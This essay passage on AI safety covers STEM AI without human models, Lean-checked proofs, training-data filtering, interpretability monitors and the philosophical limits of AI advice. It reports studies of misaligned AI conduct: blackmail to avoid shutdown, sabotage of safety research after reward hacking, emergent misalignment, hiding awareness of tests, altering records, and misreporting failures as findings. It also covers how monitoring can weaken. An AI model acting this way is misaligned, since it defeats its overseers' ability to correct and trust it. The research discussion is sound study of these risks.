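In February 2021, Garrabrant discussed this with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had criticized the 2019 argument. Garrabrant argued that it may be possible to build AI that does advanced science without modeling people, often called *STEM AI* (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). He also argued that such AI may be substantially safer, and that it may be enough to get humanity through the dangerous period in AI development. He gave the last claim only a small probability, but thought it likely enough that all three were true to deserve a lot of attention.

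By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed. In 2019 he and Kumar had stressed that modeling people is close to manipulating them. He now cared most about whether an overseer looking inside a system could tell permitted thinking from forbidden thinking. If all thinking about people is forbidden, the overseer has to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, and Garrabrant guessed that researchers might manage this after some twenty years of hard work. If the AI may think about people but not manipulate them, the overseer has to tell acceptable thoughts about people from manipulative ones, and he saw no hope of doing that for a superintelligent system.

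This seems right but incomplete. An honest adviser and a con artist both think about what their client knows, fears and wants. They differ in what they intend to do with that knowledge, and such an intention would be much harder to find inside a network than the subject the network was working on.

Shah agreed that some tasks call for more knowledge of people than others, and that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He thought the task mattered more than the training method, but during the conversation he came to think that the method can also make a difference. If people supervise how an AI reasons, and not just its results, the AI learns about them from their feedback. This adds almost nothing to what a marketing system already knows, but it might multiply a physics system's knowledge of people by ten (a figure Shah made up on the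 spot).

Closely watching an AI's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it going wrong, but using what people see to train the AI also teaches it about them. This makes it hard to combine close supervision with keeping the AI from learning much about people. Garrabrant's approach would give up some of this supervision. He admitted that the AI might then have to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and that people might find the result very hard to understand.

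Shah's main objection was that AI systems that know little about people couldn't compete, because people already know how to reason and it is much easier for an AI to learn reasoning from them than to discover it from scratch. He had made a related argument in terms of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of goals an AI might be pursuing, so ten bits narrow about a thousand possible goals down to one. The most useful AI will have the most bits and interpret them correctly, but those bits are also a model of people, so a developer can't get all of that usefulness without modeling people.

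He also worried more about STEM AI as it got stronger. A slightly superhuman system that knew little about people would find it hard to deceive them. But a vastly more capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, start learning about the world to get them, and discover people. It could then quickly learn whatever it needed to know. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever. Even while an AI was still ignorant of people, he found it frightening that it might understand agents in general and attack its operators without knowing they were human. He found an AI with detailed knowledge of people more frightening still.

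Both men thought STEM AI was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted people to explore it because he didn't think any other plan was likely to work either. Shah was more optimistic about overseeing systems that do model people, and thought this approach was at least a hundred times more likely to succeed. So they disagreed mostly about how well oversight will work, and only partly about human models.

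### A theorem from a general model

Since then, mathematics has been a good test of the argument. In 2021, the hope was that STEM AI would resemble the self-taught Go programs, which did not need to know anything about human beings. The leading mathematical systems of 2026 are instead general models that learned from human writing.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that, under the equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite at a point in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math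 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI in a passage Willison quotes on his weblog. In that time they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

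The episode supports Shah on competitiveness. General systems reached the result first, and it could be trusted without keeping them ignorant of people. Lean checks a proof independently, whatever the system knows about its readers, and rejects it if one step doesn't follow, however persuasive mathematicians would find it. In terms of the invented numbers, the share of bad proofs that pass is close to zero, so a proof that passes is almost certainly good, even if good proofs are very rare.

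The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had the opposite experience with a related proof, which they found using language models. Lean confirmed that the proof was correct, but Buckmaster said the models' English explanation was barely readable, Scientific American reported. The two had to work through it step by step to write a version other researchers could follow. A referee who judged the proof by the models' explanation alone might have sent it back.

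People still had to read the statement at the top of the proof, because Lean can't check whether it is the one mathematicians cared about. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that the published material narrowed the claim OpenAI had announced. Reading one statement carefully still takes human judgement, though it is a far smaller job than judging a whole transit plan.

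Lean also checks only the proof. If an agent had spent part of those 88 hours trying to break into somebody's computer, the proof would still have passed. A correct proof therefore doesn't show that the system that produced it can be trusted with a laboratory. The British government's AI Security Institute uses the word *monitorability* for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

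There is no such checker for values. A health ministry could write its principles for allocating NG1 in Lean and have a computer confirm that a plan follows from them. That might be useful, since it would expose a contradiction that the ministry had missed. But Lean would also accept a valid argument from the premise that only rich patients matter. The ministry would still have to judge the premises, and an AI with a good model of people could have learned which premises sound best to a ministry.

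The Navier–Stokes case therefore weakens the claim that contained AI needs to be ignorant of people, but the audit argument still applies to questions of value. In mathematics, developers can get much of the safety that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted by having a machine check the answer. Drug design comes close, because whether a molecule kills bacteria doesn't depend on how persuasive it looks to people. Work that depends on a person finding the answer convincing is still vulnerable to manipulation.

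### Leaving things out of the training data

Developers who still want an ignorant system could try to leave the unwanted knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge about biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was far less effective on the filtered models than on models given safeguards after training.

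Filtering can also be quite precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that filtering out single tokens harmed a model's other abilities less than filtering out whole documents. Token filtering also worked better on bigger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical skill as they would have without the filter.

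These results are encouraging for limits on subject matter. A developer could plausibly sell a chemistry assistant that had never learned virology. The results are much weaker evidence that a developer could keep a model from learning about people, because people wrote nearly all the training data, whatever its topic. Novels contain a lot of information about how people think, but so do customer complaints, code comments, and mathematics papers that answer objections a reader might raise. Removing all such text would leave very little to train on. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which would avoid the problem but give up the human text that made general models so capable.

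A filtered model can also learn from what people show it later. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the dangerous information if somebody gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. A mathematical agent trained without any psychology could pick some up from a library it was allowed to search, or from its users' replies. A developer who wanted it to stay ignorant would have to control what it read for as long as it was in use.

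### Narrow training with broad effects

If a general model has to keep its knowledge of people, developers could further train it only for technical work and hope the rest of its behavior doesn't change. This looks less safe than it sounds, because research on *emergent misalignment* has found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity. When later asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It did this about 20 percent of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, and the original GPT-4o never did. In a control experiment,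 the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples didn't start giving such answers to unrelated questions.

The code was the same in the control, so the difference apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it. A plausible explanation is that the model already knew in detail what malicious people are like, and training it to plant security holes made it behave more like one of them in general. A chess program knows nothing about people, so training it on bad moves would only make it play bad chess.

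*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found something similar in more realistic conditions at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

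Both experiments support Kumar and Garrabrant's point about bugs, though in an unexpected way. A flaw in technical training also affected how the model treated people, probably because the model had learned what such a flaw implies about a person's character. The effects of training that implies good character might spread in the same way, which could be useful. A developer who further trains a general model only on theorems can't assume that this affects only its work on theorems, and would have to test how the model treats people too.

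### Checking what a model is thinking about

Garrabrant's proposal also needs somebody to confirm that a system isn't thinking about people, and researchers have made real progress on this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a tool they built to turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, into ordinary English. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and another copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activations match the originals, so a description that leaves out too much leads to a poor match.

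The descriptions showed that models had inferred details about their users from context, such as their gender or occupation. In a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The engineers can learn from tests in their made-up cities only if the AI behaves the same way in a real city, and a system that recognizes a test without mentioning it may not.

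It is easier to build a tool that finds a model's thoughts about its reviewers than one that shows it has none. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to list the concepts a model represents partway through a computation. Their changes mostly discard sources of noise, and a further step filters out spurious words. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. If the word "reviewer" appeared on the list while a model was supposed to be working on fluid flow, that would be a good reason to investigate. A list without such words would be much weaker evidence that the model had no thoughts about its reviewers.

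Showing that a whole kind of thinking is absent would take something closer to a full account of how the network works. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years pursuing one. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Garrabrant guessed that his check might take twenty years of serious effort, and two of the groups best placed to make that effort have now put other work first, though neither has shown that the check is impossible.

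Meanwhile, the easier method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey concludes that inspecting activations directly has become more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools for doing this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

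On a project the size of the Navier–Stokes proof, even a very good detector of thoughts about people would raise too many false alarms for people to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised only one per million tokens. Over 130 billion tokens it would raise 130,000, or about 25 a minute for 88 hours. Another AI would have to sort the alarms, and it would need a good human model of its own to recognize an attempt at manipulation.

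## Why solving technical problems may not be enough

Suppose containment works. AI systems design drugs and prove theorems, none of them tricks its reviewers, and people decide what to do with the results. Things could still go badly, because some of those decisions turn on philosophical questions that nobody knows how to settle. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, set out this worry in a short post, after pressing it since the early days of AI safety with, by his own account, little success. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

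1. A good long-run future depends on getting hard philosophical questions right.
2. People can't yet answer those questions reliably.
3. Technical AI brings forward the decisions that depend on them.
4. So people need either more time before those decisions or help in making them.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples of such questions, including which beings matter morally for their own sake and what makes something conscious. Suppose a company wants to run a hundred million copies of a model as unpaid workers. This might be an unprecedented horror if the copies can suffer, but it is cheap labor if they can't. The chemists behind NG1 could check a lab dish to see whether the bacteria had died, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model can suffer.

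### How much has to go right

William_S, commenting on Dai's post, pointed out that a pretty good future may need much less philosophy than the best possible one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people have an 80 percent chance of answering each of ten independent questions correctly, they have about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right, but a 64 percent chance of getting the necessary answers if a good future depends on only two. Dai agreed there was "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but he didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of disaster should count on it.

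Another commenter, Shmi, gave the example of Soviet physicists who rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. The approach later produced the most precise theory in physics, and the inconsistency is still there. Perhaps AI can also go well without anyone resolving the foundations. But physicists could trust an inconsistent theory because its predictions matched their measurements. Someone who acts on a flawed theory of which minds can suffer may never get a measurement that reveals the flaw.

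Carlsmith accepts a narrower version of the first step. He notes that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. They misjudge whether a remark was dishonest, or argue for decades about whether a fetus is a person. Such mistakes can do serious harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they set people permanently on the wrong course. Edge cases also tend to matter less, often because of the same features that make them edge cases. Someone who values life doesn't have to care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. Carlsmith wants people to take the next few steps well, which they can do without knowing where they will eventually end up.

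This seems to be the right version of the claim. It narrows the list to questions where a wrong answer would be hard to undo, but some questions remain. If the company runs its hundred million workers and they turn out to matter morally, switching them off may wrong them again. Keeping options open is good advice, but people need some philosophy to recognize which options they are about to close.

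### Whether there are right answers

If these questions have no right answers, people can't be failing to find them. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. In his example, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments. People could still care a great deal about which way is chosen, because one way of extending their values feels like their own and another doesn't. For this reason he describes the philosophy he wants from AI as "human-like" instead of correct. Teaching it may be less like teaching physics and more like raising someone in a culture.

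The second step still holds despite this objection if it is restated as the claim that people can't yet say how they would want their values extended, whether or not there is a fact of the matter. This version also makes it harder to know whose philosophy an AI should learn. In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai argued that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of what they believe must be wrong. A developer apparently has to either impose one tradition on everyone or get the AI to reproduce the whole range of them, and Dai found neither option acceptable. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose intentions an AI should follow, and leaves both questions open.

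*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog), is more optimistic about what people already know. He thinks philosophers have learned some difficult things, such as that logical positivism is false. Positivists held that a statement had no factual meaning if nobody could verify it and it wasn't true by definition. Rejecting that view is a fair example of progress, but it was slow, and no government had to make an irreversible decision that depended on the answer in the meantime.

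### Less time, and five ways out

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in under four days, but a health ministry would still take about as long as before to decide who should get NG1. If AI speeds up technical work but not reasoning about values, people will face decisions about values sooner and be no better prepared to make them.

In the comments on Dai's post, Rohin Shah asked how much of this was about AI, since people handle unfamiliar moral questions badly and any kind of progress produces them. Dai said it sounded reasonable that AI mostly made an existing problem more urgent, and that he would still be quite worried in a world without AI. Shah also argued that technology has always moved faster than philosophy, so the third step depends on whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it would have anyway.

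Dai listed five ways for AI to go right despite the difficulty:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in, so that AI can solve the problems itself. Dai calls this solving *metaphilosophy*.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or runs simulations of people to work on the problems.
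4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonization, and takes thousands or millions of years over a *long reflection*, in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible.
5. AI systems remain *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AI systems keep them safe until they have solved the problems.

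Shmi called this an argument from lack of imagination, since listing five routes doesn't rule out a sixth. Dai answered that he had only claimed to list the routes people had thought of. He said that if every plausible approach looks hard after years of trying, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. This is reasonable, although the evidence is weaker because very few people had been trying.

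Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, and that a corrigible AI that knows this will take care not to corrupt them. Dai saw several problems with this. Companies compete for customers, so their AI will probably defer to its users, including those who don't care about philosophy or caution. If it defers to the company instead, the people who run the company gain enormous power, which can corrupt them too. An AI that is unsure what its users want has to ask them, but the wording of the question may change the answer.

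Shah thought incentives and policy could deal with people who corrupt others' values on purpose. For most of the rest of the problem, he asked why the overseers couldn't work on it with the AI's help. That would be a good answer if AI were good at this sort of work, but Dai doubted it would be, because understanding philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical problem. Their real disagreement was about whether an obedient AI could help much with philosophy.

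### Whether wisdom lags behind skill

In June 2026, Dai discussed this with Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought. They asked, among other things, whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, math and science. Wisdom here means both strategic competence and *philosophical competence*, the ability to reason well about questions with no agreed method for settling them.

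In 2019, Dai gave two main reasons to expect AI's philosophical ability to lag behind its technical ability. First, developers can train a program very hard on technical work because experiments and simulations correct it when it goes wrong. Philosophy has no comparable check, so a system trained just as hard to produce convincing philosophy could go wrong without anybody noticing. Second, customers pay for technical ability, so a company deciding where to spend its next billion dollars will probably choose coding over metaethics.

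Shah replied to both. He said philosophy might even be easier to automate, because philosophers have put a great deal of writing online, while many experiments are slow and yield little data. And since humans are only just capable of philosophy, AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy than in technology. Dai admitted that people developed philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, so AI might develop it too, but he thought it risky to rely on that.

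The market has since developed as Dai expected, at least in what the companies advertise. Researchers can partly test whether judgement has lagged. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on tasks that took judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

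The next month, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a related test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains.

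This evidence is the nearest thing to a measurement of Dai's lag, though none of it involves philosophy. The most telling result may be that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, yet Hong found Astra 17 points behind on real work. So a model's score on checkable questions can be a poor guide to its judgement. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt that a large lag is inevitable, since one developer's model lags much less than the other's. And the models are improving. Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

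A similar pattern appears in science on a larger scale. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in pluralistic fields, where theories keep changing and a good idea depends on interpreting its context, and ethics is surely such a field.

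### Why obedient AI still has to interpret

A supporter of contained AI could accept all this and reply that AI should therefore stay out of philosophy and follow instructions. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why that is difficult. Instructions use words like "honest" and "harmful", which people learned to apply in a limited range of situations. An AI will have to decide how these words apply in situations outside that range. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution generalization. Philosophers do something very similar when they test a principle on strange cases in search of reflective equilibrium.

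For example, a ministry might tell an AI system to plan the supply of NG1 without harming patients. Withholding the drug from somebody who would recover slowly without it may or may not count as harm. The system has to decide whether it does in order to follow the instruction, and asking about every such case would save the ministry little work. A program that only designs molecules doesn't face this problem, because nobody gives it instructions about harm, but a research agent that orders chemicals and hires contractors does, even if its developers have tightly restricted it to one subject.

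Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but have no settled view of emotional rhetoric. An AI that can predict how listeners will react to everything it says will constantly face such unclear cases. Carlsmith argues that it may not be able to ask a person for guidance, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may not be time, or explaining it may itself require manipulation if the AI knows that its wording will determine the answer. He thinks large-scale manipulation by AI systems would count as an existential catastrophe.

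He argues that an AI needs both the capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse after reflection and the disposition to do that kind rather than another. He expects advanced AI to get the capability eventually, since a superintelligence would know very well how people would extend their own concepts. So he worries more about disposition, though he adds that it may matter whether the capability arrives early enough.

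An AI could meet Carlsmith's standard with a slightly odd concept of honesty, because it could still be honest in all the cases that count, just as two people with different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. Killing people and lying about one's motives are wrong on any reasonable view, so an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize them as wrong. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AI that reliably avoids the obvious disasters, then using it to help with the finer questions. But manipulation can't be left for the second step, because the AI helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

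One reader replied that a world where people face this problem is "absurdly dangerous", which suggests not building such AI at all. This is a good argument for containment, but it applies less to the assistants and agents people already use, which have to interpret words like "harmful" every day. Dai replied that if AI comes to outdo people at most things but lags or goes wrong in philosophy, it may by then be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, if the AI realized that it was bad at philosophy and that this was a reason to stop, but he didn't expect that kind of insight by default.

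### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has some evidence on disposition. In an earlier study, models in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried different ways to train this out of older Claude models. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were roughly these:

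| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Rate of bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with the reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good conduct did little by themselves but much more when they included the reasons. The advice data was the most efficient by far, although it looked least like the tests. In the tests the AI faced a dilemma and could take actions, while in the advice data a person had the dilemma and the AI only talked. Claude wrote this data by drafting a person's question, answering it, and then rewriting the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.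 Without the rewriting, the rate rose to 19 percent.

In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on cases like the tests could hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

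This result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep values out of AI training. Training a model to advise people on dilemmas, which is deliberation support, made it safer when it acted on its own. Good character seems to have spread from a narrow task to the model's other behavior, much as bad character did in the earlier experiments on insecure code.

It is only partial evidence for what Carlsmith wants. Blackmail is obviously wrong, so the tests didn't require a model to extend a concept to a case that puzzles people. The model also learned to reason in line with a document Anthropic had written, and such tests can't show whether the document is right. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that they can't rule out harmful behavior their tests miss. Other researchers looked for such behavior in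 simulated workplaces, and Anthropic published their findings, which included agents that altered records and hid a change to some code.

### Whether AI can do philosophy

Dai's argument leads to asking AI for help, which is useful only if AI can give it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models give better answers than most undergraduates and somewhat worse answers than PhD students. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AI will probably get closer than people do, so he argues for handing major decisions over to it.

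He has three general reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so it could progress quickly once there is plenty of AI to do it. People evolved some philosophical ability even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so developers who aim for that ability directly should do better. And very advanced AI will provide a huge amount of intelligence for inventing better methods. The third reason depends on AI being good at inventing methods for philosophy, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with evolution is better, though developers can aim directly only at what they can recognize.

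One of the two methods he describes in some detail is a ladder of evaluators. People can generally recognize better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions. Developers could use those grades to train the systems until they were somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could build several ladders and trust the conclusions common to all of them.

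The ladder fails if graders at some level can no longer recognize work better than their own. In an interview with Adelstein for Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that this repeated grading works well enough, and so far the recent evidence supports him. Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with expert scientists, and Epoch's models rated their own output above better human work. A grader with that bias would pass models that resembled it, so each generation would rate the next one highly. The scientists in the study had a milder form of this bias, favoring ideas similar to their own. But Evans also describes a small model, trained on the scientists' ratings, that judged ideas about as consistently as human peer reviewers do. That makes the first level of grading seem achievable, though there are no expert ratings to train on at higher levels.

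Agreement between ladders is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three systems each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. When all three agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but still only 70 percent of the time if they learned from the same books and make the same mistakes. The ladders might also never agree. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never reach the same view.

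The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs. Some would rely heavily on intuitions, others would favour simple theories, and others would give judgements about cases more weight than general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust the best performer on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

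The plan replaces a grader's taste with a real score, which is a great advantage. But good scores in science are a reason to trust a system's philosophy only if both subjects reward the same habits of thought, and he grants that they might not. Perhaps science mostly rewards simple theories that fit the data, while ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions. Two systems might predict equally well how fast resistance to NG1 will spread, yet disagree about who should get the drug, because one trusts its judgement about the patient in front of the doctor and the other trusts a principle about saving the most lives. Their forecasting records would give the ministry no reason to choose one over the other. He suggests combining the best systems, which would soften the disagreement without settling it. The plan also requires people to build several superintelligences before they know which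 of them to trust.

### Competence and obedience

Dai has more recently raised a problem that would remain even if one of these methods worked. Philosophers haven't settled what values are. Some think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, some think a person's real values are the ones they would reach in reflective equilibrium, and others think neither. A competent philosopher today, human or AI, should therefore be unsure which view is right. If moral facts exist, they may conflict with what people tell the AI to do. And if the AI's real values are the ones it would reach on reflection, they may differ from any human's. So an AI that reasons well can't be certain that it should obey people.

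Training that rewards certainty about obedience might then damage the AI's reasoning. Dai suggests the AI might settle on the view that there are no moral facts, because that view causes the least trouble. It might accept uncertainty in general but not apply it to itself. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them, which would be the worst of the three for anyone trying to check what it thinks. Carlsmith notes a related danger in a footnote, that an AI committed to honesty could reflect, decide that honesty is misguided, and start deceiving people.

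Uncertainty doesn't have to lead to disobedience, though. A doctor who is unsure whether there are moral facts can still refuse to operate without consent, partly because someone who may be wrong has reason to let others stop them. *Teaching Claude Why* gives a small example. The best of the instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used to produce training data told the model to admit when it was unsure what was right, object loudly to rules it found unjust, and still leave the final decision to humans. Models trained on that data behaved much better. But those models knew less about many things than the people they deferred to, and Dai is worried about an AI that knows it is the better philosopher.

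Developers could also split the work between systems. One would do philosophical research but have no goals of its own to apply it to, and separate tools would carry out instructions without doing philosophy. This would keep doubts raised by the research from affecting the tools. People would then have to judge arguments from a system that reasons better than they do and decide which to act on.

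## Ways AI can help people deliberate

AI tools that help people deliberate differ mainly in how much of the judging the AI does. Most of them don't need an AI that reasons about values better than people do.

| Form | What the AI supplies | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Facts, and how far to trust them | Decide what matters and weigh it up |
| Questioning | Doubts about a person's reasoning | Answer them and reach a conclusion |
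| Advising | A recommended choice | Accept it, reject it or rethink the values behind it |
| Mediating | A statement that several people might accept | Criticize it and decide whether to adopt it |

Suppose Helen's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. A nearby care home has a vacant room, but he doesn't want it. Helen has a full-time job an hour's drive away and has to decide whether to press him to move. She needs facts, such as how likely he is to fall again. She also has to decide how much risk he should be free to take in his own house, and how much of her life she owes him.

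### Facts, and how far to trust them

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that near-term AI could make possible, though Forethought expects the tools people eventually build to look different in some cases. One proposal is *deep briefing*, which Forethought compares to having an expert chief of staff. The system would talk with Helen about the decision, read whatever emails and documents she let it see, and research the rest. It would look at how similar decisions tend to turn out, suggest options and look for their weak points. Helen would get a short brief with a confidence level for each point, and she could expand any part. She might learn what visiting carers cost, or that the home offers trial stays, an option she hadn't thought of.

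Chatbots can already do part of this, but Forethought sees two obstacles to doing it well. First, much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, such as how Helen's father behaves when he feels cornered. Second, language models give good generic advice for common situations but do worse the more the answer depends on details.

Even a brief involves some judgement, because something has to come first. If Helen reads about broken hips before she reads about how her father likes to spend his days, she may decide differently than if she had read the same facts in the reverse order. Forethought's design also highlights the top options, which brings it close to advising.

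*Reliability tracking* could help Helen judge the care home's brochure. The tool described in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) would collect a person's or organization's past public statements, pick out factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. If the company had promised night nurses at its other homes and never hired them, Helen would see a warning. Early prototypes exist. Forethought estimates that assessing one track record could cost anything from cents to hundreds of dollars, but it expects bigger problems in getting people to use and trust the ratings and in avoiding lawsuits. For vague claims, it suggests averaging over the plausible meanings, but "compassionate care" has so many that Helen would learn very little from the average.

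Helen also needs to know how far to trust the AI. Forethought proposes an open set of tests for what it calls *epistemic virtue*, which includes clarity, accuracy about uncertainty, and freedom from flattery and manipulation. One kind, the flip test, changes a detail that shouldn't matter. A tester could describe Helen's situation twice, once as if she hoped to hear that her father should move and once that he should stay. The AI is flattering her if its answer changes to match what she hopes to hear.

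Other tests would score probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule uses the squared error as a penalty. Suppose 60 percent of people like Helen's father fall again within a year. A system that gives a probability of 60 percent gets an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A system that exaggerates the probability to 90 percent gets a larger average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

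The full set of tests is still only a proposal, and it would miss some faults. For example, a system that always recommended care homes, whatever its users hoped to hear, would pass the flip test. Scoring rules also don't apply to value judgments, such as the claim that safety matters more than independence.

### Questions instead of answers

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposed an AI that would question people as Socrates did. The user states a view, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user makes the final decision.

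Suppose Helen says that her father has to move because his house isn't safe. The assistant might ask whether people in care homes fall less often, and whether "safe" means safe from injury or also from loneliness. If she defended his right to keep driving last year, it could ask why the same principle doesn't apply now. It could tell her how the main ethical theories, the law and common sense treat a competent adult's choice to take a risk. Lara and Deckers would also have it watch for things that impair her judgement, such as hunger and lack of sleep, and help her work out how to act on her decision.

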